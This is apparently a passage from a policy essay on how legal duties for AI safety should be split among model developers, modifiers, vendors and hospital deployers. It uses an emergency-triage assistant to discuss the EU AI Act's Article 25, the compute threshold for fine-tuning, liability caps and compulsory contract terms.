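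A general-purpose model has no single task to test. Developers measure broad abilities such as reasoning, but Wang and colleagues find that these scores are often a poor guide to performance in a particular job. Performance can also change with a vendor's instructions or fine-tuning examples. A bank or hospital therefore still has to test the finished product, even if the developer has tested the model thoroughly.

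Liability law also has trouble separating the model from the product. Under the American component parts doctrine, a supplier is generally liable only if its component was defective or it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product. The doctrine is easy to apply to a faulty tyre, but Wang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes the component itself, so a court may have to reconstruct what each company did before it can decide who caused a wrong answer.

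Supporters of technology-neutral regulation generally want regulators to focus on uses and consequences, which supports leaving much of the work to sector regulators. This is right for local risks, but it is wasteful when 40 banks and 500 hospitals each look for the same flaw, which only the model's developer can remove.

### The EU AI Act's division of duties

The AI Act gives separate duties to each of the three main roles:

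- Model providers must give companies that build on their models information about what the models can and cannot do. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models also have duties on testing, security and incident reporting.
- Providers of high-risk systems have the most duties. They must manage risks, document the system, assess whether it meets the Act's requirements and monitor it after sale. They must report a serious incident within 15 days at the latest, and sooner in some cases.
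- Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system in use and immediately tell the provider about a serious incident.

Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the vendor would normally have the duties of a system provider. But in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The rules for model providers have applied since August 2025, so until December 2027 the Act regulates the developer of the model behind the assistant, while the vendor's main duties do not yet apply.

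Article 25 of the Act deals with companies that change roles. Under the current text, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* reproduces, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name on the system;
- substantially modifies the system, and it remains high-risk; or
- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documents, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing where relevant. This is close to what a hospital or vendor would need to investigate an invented dose.

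A large exception is that the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly stated that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Suppose a hospital gives all its staff a general chatbot, and nurses start asking it which patients are most urgent. The hospital might become the provider of a high-risk triage system without planning to. If the chatbot company's terms forbid high-risk uses, the hospital would have a provider's duties but no right under this rule to the information it needs to fulfil them.

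A company that really forbids a use should not have to support it, but this exception is hard to defend if the company advertises the same chatbot to emergency departments. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, asks the European Commission to clarify what form such a restriction must take and whether technical safeguards must support it. He also warns that if occasional use is enough to change a system's purpose, many ordinary deployers will become providers. An AI agent could start doing high-risk work without anyone at the hospital deciding that it should.

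Article 25 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and help they will give. The amended text explicitly includes suppliers of AI models. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that Parliament's negotiators had backed this change in March. This rule lacks the exception for forbidden uses, so Schnurr finds it unclear whether a company that has forbidden high-risk uses might still owe help as a supplier.

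### One responsible company before sale, shared duties afterwards

Meyers and colleagues propose that one company, such as the vendor, should be mainly responsible for showing that a product complies before it goes on sale. After that, they propose, every company involved should share the information that the others need to meet their own duties and resolve incidents quickly. A regulator or injured patient could then go to any of them for answers without first working out how the supply chain fits together.

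The reason for the change is that checks before sale are based on risks people already expect. Once hospitals are using the product, an unexpected problem may arise, and the company with the information needed to fix it may have no formal role in doing so.

Schnurr gives an example of a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before an operation. The others use that estimate, directly or indirectly, to advise on anaesthetic, set alarms for patients who are getting worse, and manage beds. The first vendor then updates its system, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system was tested with the old risk scores, so it may now miss patients it would have caught before, even though nobody has changed it.

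Each vendor may have followed the rules. The update was planned and improved the first system, so it probably would not count as a substantial modification. But a short warning before the update would have let the hospital and the other vendors test the systems together. Requiring this warning is much less burdensome than making the first vendor responsible for every product that might use its scores.

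The AI Act only partly provides for this kind of cooperation. Meyers and colleagues note that if an assistant runs on a model below the systemic-risk level, the Act does not require the model's developer and the companies using it to tell one another about serious incidents. It also does not specify what happens to a company that fails to give others the information they need. Meyers and colleagues recommend an industry-wide incident database, similar to those for software vulnerabilities and aviation safety.

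Shared responsibility could lead each company to wait for another to act. Companies may also fear that a warning will expose trade secrets or be used against them in court. A workable rule would therefore have to specify who must be warned and by when. For example, the vendor could be required to tell the developer within 72 hours about any dangerous answer that seems to come from the model, and the developer to warn other customers once it confirms the fault.

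### Companies that modify a model

A company that changes someone else's model can undo the developer's safety work. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. The triage vendor could unknowingly do the same by fine-tuning on ordinary patient notes.

The paper compares three ways for governments to respond:

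- They could regulate modifiers directly. A regulator could then act against the company that created the danger, but it would have to supervise thousands of businesses and individuals, many with little money.
- They could make the original developer plan for modifications, for instance by screening customers, restricting fine-tuning or leaving a safety margin. There are far fewer developers to supervise, but many of these measures are impractical for open-weight models. Developers might also monitor customers too closely or ban useful changes.
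- They could introduce no new duties, and instead clarify how negligence law applies or publish voluntary guidance. This would cost less, but courts are slow and a reckless modifier can ignore guidance.

The paper recommends voluntary guidance in any case, and that any future regulation of developers cover the risks of modification. It recommends regulating modifiers only if harm continues. Even then, the duties would apply only to people who modified an already regulated model and either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had another reason to think the risk might have become unacceptable. They would have to register and show that the change was safe or that they had dealt with the added risk.

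This test suits someone who deliberately removes safeguards, but it might miss the triage vendor, who had no reason to suspect a problem. As a simple remedy, the developer could supply a standard set of safety tests for modifiers to rerun after fine-tuning.

The AI Act does not settle when someone who modifies a model takes over the developer's duties. The Commission's rule of thumb sets the threshold at a modification that uses a third of the compute used to train the original model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests ways to address the uncertainty by contract.

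Suppose the vendor fine-tunes a model with 300 billion active parameters that took 7.2 × 10^25 operations to train. A third of that is 2.4 × 10^25. The vendor trains once on 10,000 notes of 500 tokens each, or 5 million tokens in total:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^6) = 9 × 10^18 operations

The threshold is about 2.7 million times higher than that. It is sensible to spare this vendor a frontier developer's duties, but the threshold is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* cites a 2023 study by Tom Davidson and colleagues of ways to improve a finished model. Most of these methods raised the model's test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

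The vendor's threshold also depends on what the developer discloses. If the vendor does not know how much compute went into a systemic-risk model, its threshold is a third of the 10^25 operations the EU uses to identify such models, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In this example, that is about a seventh of the threshold that would apply if the developer disclosed the figure. The Commission describes the rule as indicative and says it may change.

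### Dividing duties by contract

Companies could settle much of the division of duties among themselves. A vendor that supplies hospitals could pay a model's developer for a promise to fix dangerous answers within a week, then make the same promise to the hospitals. If each company knew the risks and could negotiate, the contracts might assign each duty to the company that could perform it most cheaply.

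Small vendors seldom have that choice. Wang and colleagues say the few companies that supply general-purpose models have immense market power. A large hospital group might be able to negotiate with one of them, but a 12-person vendor will probably have to accept its standard terms or find another model. Meyers and colleagues expect small companies to struggle even to get every supplier to sign the written agreement that the AI Act requires.

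Standard terms for cloud and AI services often limit the supplier's liability to what the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose the vendor pays the developer $300,000 a year, and a patient wins $5 million from the vendor because of a fault in the model. The vendor could then recover at most $300,000 from the developer and would have to pay the other $4.7 million itself. If the vendor went bankrupt, the patient could lose most of the compensation. The EU's new product liability rules may let the patient sue the developer directly, and a contract between the companies cannot remove that right.

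A legislature can also make certain terms compulsory. The EU's DORA requires contracts for important technology services to give financial firms and their regulators rights to inspect and audit the supplier, so a small bank does not have to negotiate for them. The AI Act requires a written agreement but leaves most of the terms to the companies. The EU's AI Office may publish template terms, but using them is voluntary.

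Three compulsory contract terms would help most deployers: prompt notice of known faults, warning before a major change to the model, and access to the records needed to investigate an incident. These terms would add to developers' costs, and if they went much further, some developers might refuse to sell to hospitals. Even good contracts would not help a power company attacked with stolen model weights, because it would have no contract with the developer, host or deployer.

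### Which duties need which kind of law

Wang and colleagues would allow rules based on a model's technical properties only if neutral regulation is impractical, the risk is severe and plausible and comes from the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms. A duty to test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release probably meets those conditions. A duty to tell customers about known faults doesn't, because it makes sense for any product that buyers cannot inspect.

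| Actor | Duty | Wording needed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Test models for dangerous abilities, and contain them during development | AI-specific: the law must identify the models or companies |
| Frontier developer | Tell customers about known faults and major changes | Neutral: any supplier of a component could have this duty |
| Developer or host storing weights | Protect them from theft | Neutral for basic security; AI-specific for extra protection of the most dangerous models |
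| Downstream modifier | Repeat safety tests after changing a model | AI-specific |
| Vendor | Show that the product is safe for its purpose, and monitor it after sale | Sector-specific, such as medical device law |
| Compute provider | Keep services secure and running | Neutral |
| Compute provider | Keep records of the largest training runs | AI-specific |
| Model-hosting platform | Act on reports of illegal material | Neutral, with AI-specific detail on when a model itself is illegal |
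| Model-hosting platform | Pass safety warnings to registered users who downloaded a model | Neutral: any distributor could have this duty |
| Deployer | Check settings, train staff and keep a manual fallback | Sector-specific |
| Anyone running an automated system | Tell the owner if the system enters a computer without permission | Neutral |
| Every company in the chain | Keep records and share what others need after an incident | Neutral, with sector-specific deadlines |
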